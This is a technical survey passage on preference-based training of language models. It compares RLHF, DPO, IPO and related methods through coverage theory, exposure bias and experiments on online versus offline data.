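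KL-penalised RLHF can't produce that policy. Its optimum multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, so a response with zero reference probability stays at zero for any finite reward. Xu and colleagues prove that every policy RLHF can reach from a dataset also minimises the DPO loss, but that RLHF cannot reach some minimisers of the DPO loss. Raising a probability from 0 to 0.9 corresponds to an infinite implicit reward, which an ordinary reward model cannot return. The two methods therefore no longer choose from the same functions, which is why this result does not contradict the equivalence theorems.

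A great deal rests on the zero. Language models turn their scores into probabilities with a softmax function, which makes every token at least slightly probable. Suppose the reference model gave the third response a probability of 0.001 and split the rest evenly between the other two. RLHF would then give the third response nine times the probability of the first if the reward model scored it higher by

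$$\beta\left(\log\frac{0.9}{0.001} - \log\frac{0.1}{0.4995}\right) \approx 8.4\,\beta$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, that is a lead of 0.84. To produce it, the reward model would only have to wrongly predict that people prefer the third response 70% of the time. More generally, Huang and colleagues show that if rewards lie between 0 and $R$, the KL-penalised optimum can make a response up to about $e^{R/\beta}$ times as probable as it was under the reference model. For $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that is a factor of 22,000, so a tiny reference probability does little to prevent a response from becoming likely.

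The example still shows a real difference, which doesn't depend on any probability being zero. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proves in general that if a policy minimises the DPO loss, it still does after the probability of every response in the dataset is reduced by the same factor, no matter where the freed probability goes.

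Training may not end at such a policy. Kim and colleagues also show that, if each response could change independently, a gradient step on the DPO loss would not change the probability of an unseen response. But a network uses the same parameters for every response. When they trained on a single pair, the probabilities of unrelated responses hardly changed, while a response close in meaning to the preferred one became noticeably more probable. Song and colleagues construct a case in which this spillover helps, where DPO raises the probability of the best response, which is missing from the dataset, while lowering the probability of every response in the dataset.

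It can also hurt. In a small test, Xu and colleagues trained small networks on eight prompts with eight possible responses each, and left many of the responses out of the preference pairs. DPO raised the probability of one unseen response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also scored unseen responses too highly, but PPO kept their probabilities low because the KL penalty applied to them. The reference probability was well above zero in this test, so it is better evidence about language models than the three-response example, though it is still a toy problem.

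### Measuring drift on the policy's own samples

Song and colleagues object to the three-response example for different reasons. DPO's implicit reward can be wrong by any amount in the example, and one comparison is taken as proof that people always prefer the first response. They therefore assume that DPO has learned nearly the right rewards for everything the reference model writes, and ask whether DPO can still fail.

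A small error in DPO's implicit rewards can make the policy infinitely bad by RLHF's own objective. Suppose again that the reference model writes only the first two responses, and that DPO's implicit rewards for both are too low by 0.01. With $\beta = 0.1$, each response then has $e^{-0.1}$, or 90.5%, of the probability it should have. The remaining 9.5% must go to the third response, which has an infinite KL penalty because the reference model never writes it. This result also depends on the reference model's probability being exactly zero. If the reference model gave the third response a probability of one in a million, the penalty for it would be about 0.11, and the practical harm would depend on how bad the response is.

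With global coverage, Song and colleagues prove that DPO's shortfall from the optimum is at most proportional to $C_{\text{glo}}$ times the typical error in its rewards. For RLHF, they replace $C_{\text{glo}}$ with the constant for local coverage, which is never larger and may be much smaller. The reason lies in the definition of the penalty, which for a single prompt is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,\big(\log\pi(y) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$$

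The sum weights each response's log-ratio by how often the policy gives that response, so estimating it requires samples from the policy. If 9.5% of the policy's probability has moved to the third response, about one sample in ten will be that response and incur a large penalty. DPO computes log-ratios only for the responses in its dataset, and those log-ratios look normal.

RLHF's guarantee also requires the reward model's scores to stay within some bound $R'$. The final policy's KL divergence is then at most $2R'/\beta$. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model with unbounded scores would make RLHF fail in the same way as DPO, but note that developers routinely clip or normalise rewards. DPO's implicit reward is a log-ratio of probabilities and has no natural bound. So the difference between the two methods comes partly from sampling and partly from having a separate, bounded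 reward model.

The local constant may not be small either. Even when the average drift is modest, the ratio for a rare response can be enormous, so Song and colleagues have to assume that the constant is reasonable. Huang and colleagues are less favorable to RLHF. Relying on earlier proofs for a simple class of policies, they group PPO with DPO among the methods that need data covering every candidate policy.

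Song and colleagues tested their explanation with a hybrid called HyPO, which trains on offline pairs with the DPO loss and samples from the current policy to estimate the KL penalty. Nobody judges these samples, so any gain over DPO comes from the penalty. In summarising Reddit posts, a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with HyPO won 50.5% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, against 44.4% with DPO, and its KL divergence was 49 rather than 69. This is good evidence that fresh samples provide part of their benefit without new judgements. HyPO still did worse than PPO, and Song and colleagues concede that their theory may not explain everything that online RLHF gains.

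Swamy and colleagues note that some successful offline methods have no reference model, and that online methods also do better on problems where staying near the reference model helps little. In their own comparison, online training still did better when both sides used the same DPO penalty. Poor control of drift is therefore one of several causes of the gap.

Better control of drift doesn't necessarily require sampling, either. Huang and colleagues propose $\chi$PO, which replaces $\log z$ in the DPO loss with $z + \log z$, where $z$ is the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. At a ratio of 22,000, the logarithm is only 10, while the added term is 22,000. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the new loss limits the ratio to roughly 11. They prove that $\chi$PO needs only single-policy coverage, even though it is entirely offline. The guarantee includes a factor that grows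 exponentially with the range of rewards, and $\chi$PO can't discover good responses that are missing from the data. But the result shows that DPO needs global coverage because of the form of its loss, not because it trains offline.

### How each round improves the next

So far the dataset has been fixed, but coverage changes if the policy generates new responses and someone labels them. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* analyses a simple form of iterative DPO, in which the current policy generates every new batch of pairs while the reference model in the loss stays the same.

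The paper measures coverage by features, which are numerical descriptions of responses. The question is how well the sampled responses vary along the features that matter under the target policy, so coverage can be good even when most individual responses have never appeared. Let $r$ be the distance between the current policy's parameters and the target's, and $C(r)$ the worst coverage at that distance. Leaving out constants and minor factors, a batch of $n$ labels brings the distance down to

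$$r_{\text{new}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{C(r)}{n}}$$

A smaller distance means better coverage, which makes the next batch more informative. Suppose coverage follows the paper's general upper bound, $C(r) = e^{2r}$, and the policy starts at a distance of 2.3, where $C$ is about 100. With 200 labels per round, the formula gives:

| Round | Distance before | Coverage constant | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
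| 1 | 2.30 | 100 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 4.1 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 1.3 | 0.08 |

An offline learner samples every pair from the starting policy, so its constant stays at 100. After the same 600 labels it would be at a distance of 0.41, and it would need about 15,000 labels to reach 0.08. Most of the on-policy advantage comes in the first two rounds. After that, coverage is close to perfect and the batch size limits further progress.

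The paper mainly compares $C\ln(1/e)$ labels for on-policy training with $C/e^2$ for any offline learner that draws from the starting model, where $e$ is the target error. With $C = 100$ and $e = 0.01$, that is about 460 labels against 1,000,000, ignoring constants. The full on-policy bound is larger. It is the maximum of $C\ln(R/e)$ and $R^2/e^2$, where $R$ limits how far the target can be from the start, and the second term is 10,000 when $R = 1$. This term arises because labels are noisy, so even with perfect coverage, cutting the error tenfold takes about a hundred times as many labels. With these values, on-policy sampling still reduces the number of labels needed, by a factor of at most about 100.

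The result requires several assumptions:

- Preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model.
- The policy's log-probabilities depend linearly on known features, and some policy of this form is the target.
- Each round finds the exact minimum of the DPO loss.
- The batch is large enough for the first round to bring an improvement, which takes roughly $C$ labels.
- Every new pair receives a label drawn from people's true preferences.

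The offline bound is also a worst case, with a starting policy chosen to make learning hard. If another model wrote the dataset, that model's coverage replaces $C$ and may be much better. On-policy sampling doesn't solve the problem of a policy that almost never writes a good response, since both kinds of learner need about $C$ labels before they can make progress.

The assumption about labels is the furthest from ordinary RLHF, where a frozen reward model scores every new response. The rounds still converge quickly there, but to the policy that is optimal under the reward model. The 460 or 10,000 labels are then calls to the reward model, which take computing time. Because rollouts add no human judgements, the offline bound still applies to the number of human judgements needed to learn people's preferences accurately.

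A second theorem in the same paper covers methods that train the policy to match differences in the reward model's scores. Because these scores contain no random labelling noise, the error falls in proportion to $1/n$, faster than the $1/\sqrt{n}$ rate with noisy labels, but it can't fall below the reward model's own error.

Even so, fresh samples helped in the paper's experiments, which all used a frozen reward model. On general chat, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model had a length-adjusted win rate of 32.0% against GPT-4 Turbo before DPO. Three passes of off-policy DPO raised it to 41.3%, while three rounds of on-policy DPO raised it to 39.8%, then 43.2%, then 45.4%. On summarisation, the off-policy model began to get worse after the first pass, while the on-policy model kept improving. The summarisation comparison isn't quite even, because the on-policy model received new reward-model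 labels in all five rounds and the off-policy model reused those from the first. The experiments support resampling with a frozen reward model, but they don't test the predicted reduction in human labels.

The paper also describes a method that needs fewer rounds. Half of each batch comes from the current policy, and the other half comes from an optimal design, a fixed distribution of prompts and responses chosen so that no response's predicted quality is too uncertain. The designed half ensures that the policy has good coverage after one round, and a second round reaches the target. The number of labels no longer depends on $C$, and the designed pairs can all be prepared before training starts. If well-chosen off-policy data can do this, on-policy sampling is valuable largely as a convenient way to get good coverage. However, building the design requires a known feature map and a separate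 calculation for every prompt, and the paper's language-model experiments don't include it.

### When a model can't express the right answer

Coverage theory usually assumes that the policy and the reward model are flexible enough for their tasks. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*. They call a model misspecified if no setting of its parameters gives the right answer, and they compare the methods assuming unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

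| | Reward model can express the true rewards | Reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can express the optimum | RLHF and DPO both reach it | DPO reaches it, RLHF may not |
| Policy can't | RLHF finds the best available policy, DPO and online DPO may not | Either can win |

With a good reward model and a weak policy, RLHF learns the true rewards and then searches for the available policy that scores highest on them. DPO picks the available policy whose log-ratios best fit the labels, which may be a different policy. Sampling new responses during training doesn't always fix this. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which online DPO does no better than offline DPO, even with a sophisticated sampling scheme, and RLHF's advantage comes from its separate reward model. With a weak reward model and a good policy, DPO does better than RLHF because it learns from the labels directly rather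 than through the weak reward model.

If the reward model and the policy are misspecified in the same way, RLHF and offline DPO tie, and online DPO can beat both. A model that can't be accurate on every response does best when it is accurate on the ones the policy currently gives. Online DPO keeps refitting its implicit reward to those responses, while RLHF's reward model was fitted to responses from the reference model. But Shi and colleagues define online DPO as getting labels from people's true preferences on each new pair, so it has information that RLHF lacks. As with the coverage result, the advantage may disappear if a frozen reward model supplies the labels.

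Shi and colleagues think the policy is more likely to be misspecified than the reward model, because its task is harder. A reward model scores a finished response, while a policy has to choose each token, so its choice of the first token must already reflect how good the possible endings are and how likely the reference model is to produce them. A simple reward can therefore require a complicated policy.

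With limited data, the harder learning problem also requires more labels. In a two-token example where the reward depends on only 10 of 1,000 features, the reward model's error shrinks roughly as $10\ln(1000)/n$, or $69/n$, and DPO's as $1000/n$, so DPO needs about 14 times as many labels. The reward model achieves this rate only with an estimator that exploits the sparsity and requires a lot of computation. In a more realistic test with GPT-2 Large and between 1,000 and 9,000 safety comparisons, ordinary reward learning also outperformed DPO's implicit reward when data were scarce. These results support using a separate reward model, whether or not the policy trains on fresh samples.

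### Recovering from one's own mistakes

An older argument for on-policy training is that mistakes compound within a single response. During supervised training, a model predicts each token from the preceding part of a correct text, but when it generates, it predicts from its own earlier tokens, including any mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. After one bad token, the model is working from text unlike what it was trained on, so it is more likely to produce another.

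*Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) uses bounds from research on imitation learning, where a system learns by copying an expert. If a model makes errors at an average rate $\epsilon$ on correct text, its total error over $T$ tokens lies between $T\epsilon$ and $T^2\epsilon$. For one error per 1,000 tokens and a response of 500 tokens, the bounds are 0.5 and 250. The lower bound applies if errors don't lead to more errors, and the upper bound if each error can corrupt everything after it. In tests on a small GPT-2 model, total error grew nearly quadratically. With ordinary sampling, accumulation added about 39% to the errors.

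Others doubted that exposure bias was a serious problem. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) pointed out that supervised training remained the dominant way to build language models despite the criticism. *Generalization in Generation* (2019) described the problem as a failure to generalise, which a better model might fix. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) proved that imitation with the logarithmic loss, which SFT uses, need not require more data for longer sequences. The proof assumes that the total payoff stays within a fixed range and that the class of policies isn't too complex. Under these conditions, letting the learner act and asking the expert for corrections has no general advantage. This result casts doubt on the quadratic growth, but it doesn't settle whether RLHF's rollouts help, because RLHF has no expert to supply the correct next token.

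Swamy and colleagues make a different objection. Interaction helps a robot because the robot can drift off course, see where it is and steer back. A language model can only add tokens, so any mistake it writes stays in the response, and it isn't obvious what recovery would mean unless the model has some way to backtrack.

The objection is strongest for short answers that a judge grades as a whole. A false statement in a two-sentence summary spoils the summary whatever comes next. But a model can recover without deleting anything. If it starts its answer about boiling eggs with "Eggs are a good source of protein", it can continue with nutrition or turn to the cooking times. PPO's rollouts include this opening, so training can reward the better continuation, while a fixed dataset may never contain the opening. In a long piece of reasoning, a model can also write that an earlier step was wrong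 and redo it. If the reward depends only on the final answer, the corrected mistake doesn't lower it. Exposure bias is therefore a stronger reason to use on-policy training for long reasoning tasks than for short replies.

The coverage results don't depend on this argument, because they treat a whole response as a single choice.

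## Experiments that change only who wrote the responses

To test whether it matters who wrote the responses, an experiment has to keep everything else the same, including the loss, the optimiser, the starting model and the judgements behind the labels. The usual comparison of PPO with offline DPO doesn't do this, but several experiments since 2024 come closer. In most of them, a policy learns more from its own responses than from a fixed dataset. In one, the opposite was true for most of the models tested, and researchers still disagree about the cause.

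### One loss, two sources of data

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, ran the most thorough of these experiments at Google DeepMind. They used IPO, a close relative of DPO with this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(\ell_w - \ell_l - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

Here $\ell_w$ and $\ell_l$ are the log-ratios of the winner and the loser, each comparing a response's probability under the policy with its probability under the reference model. DPO uses the same two log-ratios, but its loss keeps falling as the gap between them grows, while IPO's loss is lowest when the gap equals a fixed target. With $\beta = 0.1$ the target is 5, so the odds of the winner over the loser should become about 150 times what they were under the reference model. IPO's loss can be computed for any labelled pair, whoever wrote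 the responses, so it can be used for both online and offline training. Tang and colleagues left out PPO because it needs on-policy samples by design and has no obvious offline version.

They took four public preference datasets, covering summaries, helpful replies, harmless replies, and side-by-side chatbot answers from the Chatbot Arena website. They trained a "golden" preference model with 11 billion parameters on the human labels, used it to relabel every pair, and treated its preferences as the truth from then on. The offline policy trained directly on the relabelled pairs. For the online policy, they first trained a much smaller proxy preference model on the same pairs, then used it to compare two new responses from the policy at every step. Both policies therefore had the same information from the golden model. Both had 770 million parameters and started from one SFT model, which had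 already trained on the preferred and rejected responses in all four datasets.

A policy that moves further from its starting point can improve or degrade more, so Tang and colleagues compared policies at equal KL divergence from the SFT model. They measured quality as the win rate against a strong fixed policy, as judged by the golden model. For both kinds of training, win rates rose with KL divergence, peaked and then fell, as over-optimisation predicts. The online policy generally did better at a given KL divergence, and it reached a higher peak on all four datasets. Its lead was large for summaries and helpful replies and smaller for the other two. Offline training had the advantage in tuning, because they varied its learning rate, $\beta$ and length but used a single configuration from earlier work for the online policy.

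### Testing the possible explanations

The result is surprising given the equivalence theorems, since both policies learned from the same labels. Tang and colleagues tested five explanations for it.

Online training might do better because its data comes from a succession of policies and so covers more kinds of response. To test this, the researchers saved every response and label from an online run, shuffled them, and trained a new policy on the result. Training on the saved data in its original order reproduced the online run almost exactly. Training on the shuffled data gave results hardly better than the ordinary offline dataset, except on the Chatbot Arena data, where it came close to online training. The two runs differ only in order, and the original order matches each response to the policy that had just written it, so this is strong evidence that freshness matters in itself. Light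 shuffling did no harm, however, so the responses don't have to come from exactly the current policy.

To test whether the responses in the fixed datasets were too poor to learn from, Tang and colleagues had the final online policy write both responses in every pair and the golden model label them. A policy trained offline on these pairs still improved only slightly on the SFT model, and its win rate stayed far below that of the policy that wrote the responses.

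The contrastive loss did not explain online training's lead either. When SFT on the winning responses replaced IPO, online training still did better, except on the Chatbot Arena data.

Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison with policies of 3 billion and 11 billion parameters on three of the datasets. Online training still did better. But on two datasets, shuffling hurt the larger policies much less, and the gap between online and ordinary offline training also narrowed, though more slowly. Variety therefore seems to explain more of the online advantage in larger models, and freshness less. Even the largest of these models is small by current standards, and the models wrote at most 128 tokens per response, so it is unclear whether the order of the data would matter at all for a far larger model.

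### Good classifiers that write badly

A policy trained with DPO or IPO can also act as a classifier that labels whichever of two responses has the higher log-ratio as the preferred one. The remaining explanation for the gap is that offline policies are poor classifiers, in which case better classification might close it.

The proxy preference models classified better than the policies, with about 70% to 90% accuracy on their training data. Offline policies reached 60% to 70% on the dataset's pairs. Online policies scored slightly under 50%, about chance, but wrote better responses than the offline policies. Among the offline policies, too, accuracy had little relation to win rate.

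The egg example shows how a policy can classify well but write badly. The reference model gave A, the answer with cooking times, 20% of the time and B, the evasive answer, 50% of the time. Suppose offline training cuts A to 2% and B to 0.5%. The log-ratios are now −2.3 for A and −4.6 for B, so the policy ranks the pair correctly and by a wide margin. But 97.5% of the time it gives a response that the pair provides no information about, such as the remark about protein.

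Tang and colleagues saw part of this pattern in their training runs. The winning responses in the dataset became less probable under every kind of training, and their probability fell most steeply in offline training. Online training can correct such a shift because the policy soon samples the responses that have gained probability.

Online policies classify the original pairs poorly because they no longer train on similar pairs. But no policy, online or offline, could rank its own responses significantly better than chance. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the optimal policy would rank these responses perfectly, so all the policies were far from the optimum that the equivalence theorems describe. This helps explain why two methods with the same optimum gave such different results.

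### Offline data from near the starting model

Having ruled out quality as a sufficient remedy, Tang and colleagues looked for offline data that did help. They compared four datasets, all labelled by the golden model:

| Who wrote the two responses | Effect of offline training |
|---|---|
| Original dataset, close to what the SFT model writes | Among the best |
| SFT model and the online policy after 800 steps | Among the best |
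| Online policy after 800 steps and after 4,000 steps | Worse |
| Online policy after 4,000 steps, both responses | Worse |

The pairs from 800 and 4,000 steps had good responses that clearly differed in quality, but training on them still gave worse results than training on pairs with at least one response from the SFT model. Responses from a model close to the starting point are on-policy for the first few updates, so training on them resembles the beginning of an online run. A developer can therefore get some of the benefit of online training at low cost by having the starting model write the pairs, as in the original DPO recipe.

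### Is judging easier to learn than writing?

Swamy and colleagues doubt that on-policy responses are valuable in themselves, because the reward model's labels add no new judgements. They ask how the extra responses could help.

In their own experiments, they trained open Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. Offline DPO used the human-labelled pairs. For the online version, they trained a reward model on the same pairs from the same SFT checkpoint, sampled 25 summaries per post from the policy, and paired the highest-scoring summary with the lowest-scoring one. They then ran DPO on these new pairs with the same settings. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as judge, the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed about the same when they trained on smaller fractions of the preference data.

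Swamy and colleagues use "online" loosely. To save computing time, they collected all the samples in one batch before training, which makes this a single round of iterative DPO. The gain therefore didn't depend on sampling at every step. The original offline pairs came from a mixture of policies. In a further experiment, the SFT model wrote both summaries in each pair and GPT-4o picked the winner. Offline DPO then roughly matched online DPO from the same starting point, so the gain did depend on who had written the offline pairs. This fits Tang and colleagues' finding that offline data works best when it comes from a model close to the starting one.

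The trained offline policy then wrote new summaries, and the reward model ranked them. Another round of DPO on these summaries improved the policy further without new human labels. In the main experiment, this also worked better than a second pass over the old pairs.

Swamy and colleagues explain the advantage by a generation-verification gap, meaning that it is often simpler to check a good answer than to produce one. Their argument runs as follows:

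1. A reward model only has to recognise a good summary, while a policy has to choose every word of one.
2. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, even when the network is large enough to represent complicated ones.
3. With limited preference data, training is therefore more likely to find a good reward model than a good policy.
4. Reinforcement learning then looks for a policy that is optimal for this simple reward model. That leaves far fewer candidates than offline DPO has, since DPO searches among all policies.

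On this account, rollouts are a practical way to train a good policy from a good reward model. Several of their measurements fit this. The reward model predicted held-out preferences better than a policy trained as a classifier on the same data, and was better at picking the best of several new summaries. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked about as well as one of the same size, which suggests that judging summaries is fairly simple. They also tested their Sudoku idea, that redundant samples might make the optimisation easier. Sampling on almost three times as many prompts barely changed the results, which counts against the idea.

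If the account is right, online training should lose its advantage where judging is no simpler than writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. They first shortened the summaries to two words, which leaves almost nothing to plan, and online training gained only about one point over offline DPO. They then replaced the preference labels with ROUGE-L, a score based on how many of a summary's words appear in the same order in a human-written reference summary. To learn this score, a reward model would have to know the reference for each post, and a policy with that knowledge could copy it. Online training brought no improvement, although there was still room for some, since a second pass of offline DPO slightly raised the score.

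The results of both tests have other explanations. There are far fewer two-word summaries than full ones, so a fixed dataset covers a larger share of them, and coverage theory also predicts a small gap. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model probably scored new summaries inaccurately because it wasn't given the references. Online training should fail with a bad reward model, regardless of why it usually succeeds.

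The results of the shuffling experiment are also hard to explain by the reward model alone. The shuffled data had the same labels from the same proxy judge as the online run. If the benefit came from having a simple judge, most of it should have remained after shuffling, but on most datasets it didn't. Yet Swamy and colleagues got a large gain from samples that grew steadily older during training, so constantly fresh samples can't be essential.

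The two sets of results are consistent if a judge's labels are most useful on responses that the policy is currently likely to write. That would also supply the missing mechanism, because new samples show which responses the policy has become likely to write, and the existing reward model can then score them.

The accounts may lead to different predictions for harder problems. Swamy and colleagues expect a wider gap on tasks that require long planning, such as those for AI agents, and no gap with unlimited preference data. The steady gap across their smaller datasets doesn't test the prediction about unlimited data, because even the full dataset may be far too small.

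### Fresh labels from a stronger judge

Labels collected during training can add information as well as keep the data current. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested online DPO with a large language model judging each new pair of responses. The policy was PaLM 2 XS, the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2, and the judge was PaLM 2 L, the largest. Offline DPO used existing pairs labeled by humans.

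Three human raters scored the resulting responses from 1 to 5 and picked the better ones:

| Task | Online DPO wins | Tie | Offline DPO wins | Mean scores, online and offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 64% | 29% | 8% | 3.95 and 3.46 |
| Helpful replies | 59% | 21% | 20% | 4.08 and 3.44 |
| Harmless replies | 60% | 36% | 4% | 4.41 and 3.57 |

Online training also clearly beat offline training on summaries when the loss was IPO or SLiC, another contrastive loss. Online training produced longer responses, which raters often favour, but its summaries still scored higher when Guo and colleagues compared responses of similar length.

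Human raters confirmed these large differences, but they can't be attributed to on-policy sampling alone. Only the online policy was trained on the judgments of a much larger model, and it also had many more labels. With 128 prompts per step, the judge had made 512,000 comparisons by step 4,000, whereas the public summarisation dataset has about 93,000 training pairs.

When Guo and colleagues used the XS model as the judge for summaries, the score from human raters fell from 3.95 to 3.41, just below the 3.46 for offline DPO. The responses still came from the current policy, so the stronger judge accounts for most of the original advantage over offline DPO. Even with the XS judge, though, the policy nearly matched offline DPO without using any human preference labels.

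They also ran online DPO with a fixed reward model, which they had trained for ordinary reinforcement learning from AI feedback. With Google's Gemini Pro as the evaluator, this version won fewer than 30% of comparisons against the version that used the live judge. Both versions trained on fresh responses. The fixed reward model may have become less reliable as the policy changed, or it may have been a weaker judge from the start. This comparison can't distinguish between the two explanations.

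### When a fixed dataset does better

A policy's own responses aren't always the better training data. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained five models with DPO on identical prompts, once with responses from the public UltraFeedback dataset and once with each model's own responses. The same preference model, PairRM, labelled both sets. The table gives each model's length-adjusted win rate against reference answers on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark with an AI judge.

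| Model | Before DPO | After the fixed dataset | After its own responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr-7B (SFT version) | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.4% | 7.2% | 4.9% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1.8% | 1.3% | 1.0% |

The changes for the last three models are small and could be partly noise. Those for Llama and Zephyr are large and go in opposite directions. Zephyr improved more with the fixed dataset in the first round, but more with its own responses in the second. After one round on the fixed dataset, a second round on the same kind of data raised its score only to 23.8%, while a round on its own new responses raised it to 33.3%.

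Sun and colleagues conclude that training has two stages. A weak model first needs varied examples, because its own samples rarely include anything good. Once it writes reasonably well, it gains more from high-quality responses, and its own are now good enough to use. To choose between the policy's responses and those in the dataset, they propose comparing the two with the preference model and training on whichever win more often. Llama's responses won 62% of these comparisons at the start, Zephyr's 40% and Phi-2's 23%. After its first round on the fixed dataset, Zephyr's won 66%. The test was right in most cases, but it failed for Zephyr after a first round on its own responses.

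This agrees with coverage theory, in which on-policy sampling can't help a policy that almost never writes a good response. It may also explain why Tang and colleagues saw no such reversal. They had already fine-tuned their starting model on the datasets' own responses, so it had less to learn from them, while Zephyr apparently had a lot to learn from UltraFeedback.

Changing who writes the responses also changes the makeup of the pairs. *DCRM* (2025) sorts preference datasets by where their responses come from, and lists a common version of UltraFeedback among those that pair responses from two different sources. When a model writes both responses in a pair, they probably resemble each other more.

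To separate quality from authorship, Sun and colleagues also trained Zephyr on responses written by Llama, which were better than the UltraFeedback responses but less varied. In the first round, training on them raised Zephyr's win rate by 5.4 points, almost the same as training on its own responses, while UltraFeedback raised it by 12.7. In the second round, Llama's responses added 8.6 points, Zephyr's own 12.5 and UltraFeedback's 3.0. Another good model's responses therefore gave much of the second-round benefit. Zephyr's own responses added about four points more, which suggests that a policy's own responses have some additional value, especially as Llama still had the higher benchmark score at that stage.

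Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, put more weight on quality, and in particular on the quality of the winners. Let $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ be the distributions from which the winning and losing responses come. If the two responses in a pair are independent, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y)}{\pi_l(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

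With $\beta = 1$ and losers written by the reference model, everything cancels except $\pi_w$, the distribution of the winners, so the policy learns to write like them. In the experiments, better winners consistently improved the trained model, while the quality of the losers made little difference. On-policy data would then help mainly when it supplies better winners.

That can explain the result for Llama, whose own responses were better than the dataset's. It doesn't explain why Llama's better responses gave worse results than UltraFeedback's in Zephyr's first round, or why Tang and colleagues gained so little from a strong policy's responses. The formula describes where perfect training with good coverage ends up, and a real policy that starts far from that point may never reach it.

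### Borrowed responses in 2026

In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) compared training a model on its own responses with training it on another model's, across seven languages. They used DPO to train the multilingual model EuroLLM-9B. For each prompt, EuroLLM wrote 64 responses and an existing reward model scored them. The researchers then paired the best response with one that scored about two standard deviations below the average. In a second version, the smaller model aya-3B wrote the responses and everything else stayed the same. The table shows how EuroLLM's scores on a set of language-understanding tasks changed after training on all the languages together.

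| Language | Own responses | aya-3B's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Danish | +1.1 | +1.7 |
| German | +1.2 | +0.5 |
| English | +0.3 | −0.4 |
| Spanish | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| French | +0.8 | +0.1 |
| Italian | −1.3 | −0.1 |
| Dutch | 0.0 | −0.7 |

Zhang and colleagues call this a sharp contrast and conclude that what matters is who wrote the data, regardless of its quality. Their results support a weaker claim. EuroLLM's own responses were ahead by 0.6 or 0.7 points in five languages and behind in two, with an average gain of 0.4 points against 0.2 for the borrowed responses. The Italian result is also unstable, since training on Italian alone with self-written responses gave a gain of 3.6. Quality could also explain the difference, because aya-3B is the weaker model, scoring 48 on the Danish tasks against EuroLLM's 65. A fairer test would borrow responses from a model at least as good as the one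 being trained. The tasks mostly measure knowledge and comprehension, which preference training may hardly affect. EuroLLM trained on its own responses beat the original model in open-ended writing, but Zhang and colleagues report no such test for the borrowed responses.

Zhang and colleagues also tried fully online DPO, with 16 new responses per prompt. On the Danish tasks it stayed within 0.2 points of the original model, while a single offline round on self-written data gained about 0.6. They treat this as only suggestive, since it covers one language and a reduced number of samples. They cite a theorem by Pan and colleagues that online DPO reduces to SFT on the winners, but the theorem assumes that the winners are fixed and only the losers are freshly sampled, so it doesn't apply here. The Danish result agrees with the other evidence that self-written data from the start of training can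 give most of the benefit.

*Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) tests the reverse approach, moving the model towards the data. It used preference pairs that other researchers had collected for a different family of image-and-text models. Plain DPO on these pairs learned slowly. SFT on the winners followed by DPO was more stable and ended with the lowest loss and the highest accuracy at ranking pairs. These results show that the mismatch between model and data hinders optimisation, but low loss and accurate ranking don't guarantee good writing, as the offline policies at Google DeepMind showed.

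The largest policy in these experiments has 11 billion parameters, and the results show no consistent trend with size. The advantage of online training shrank as the T5 policies grew, but among the five models that Sun and colleagues tested, the strongest gained most from its own responses. Most of the evidence also depends on AI judges, whose win rates may count over-optimisation as improvement if they favour the same features as the reward model. Swamy and colleagues partly addressed this by measuring their policies on the training objective, without GPT-4o, and the online policies were still ahead. That shows better optimisation, which people may or may not notice in the responses. Guo and colleagues ran the only comparison that relied on human raters, but they also changed the judge that supplied the training labels.

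## Supervised training on preferred responses alone

Most of the experiments so far used a contrastive loss. Taken literally, supervised training on preference data means SFT on the preferred responses alone. This usually gives worse results than DPO or RLHF when done once on a fixed dataset, but it can come close to reinforcement learning, at least in mathematics, when repeated on fresh samples.

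### Ways to choose what to imitate

The simplest method is preference fine-tuning (Pref-FT), which is SFT on the preferred response in each pair. If annotators rate responses individually, a developer can train only on the highly rated ones, as OpenAI did for its FeedME models. Neither method needs a reward model.

A reward model lets developers choose training responses more strictly. In best-of-n distillation, also known as rejection sampling, SFT imitates the highest-scoring of several responses that the model wrote to each prompt. In *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF, Lambert gives 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt as typical. He says developers can either keep the best response to each prompt or pool all the responses and keep the highest-scoring ones overall. Pooling favours easy prompts and can leave hard ones out of the training data. In his textbook, Lambert calls rejection sampling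 one of the most widely used methods of preference training and one of the least documented. Llama 2's developers used it. Reward-weighted regression (RWR) keeps every response and multiplies its SFT loss by $e^{r/\beta}$, so that better responses count for more.

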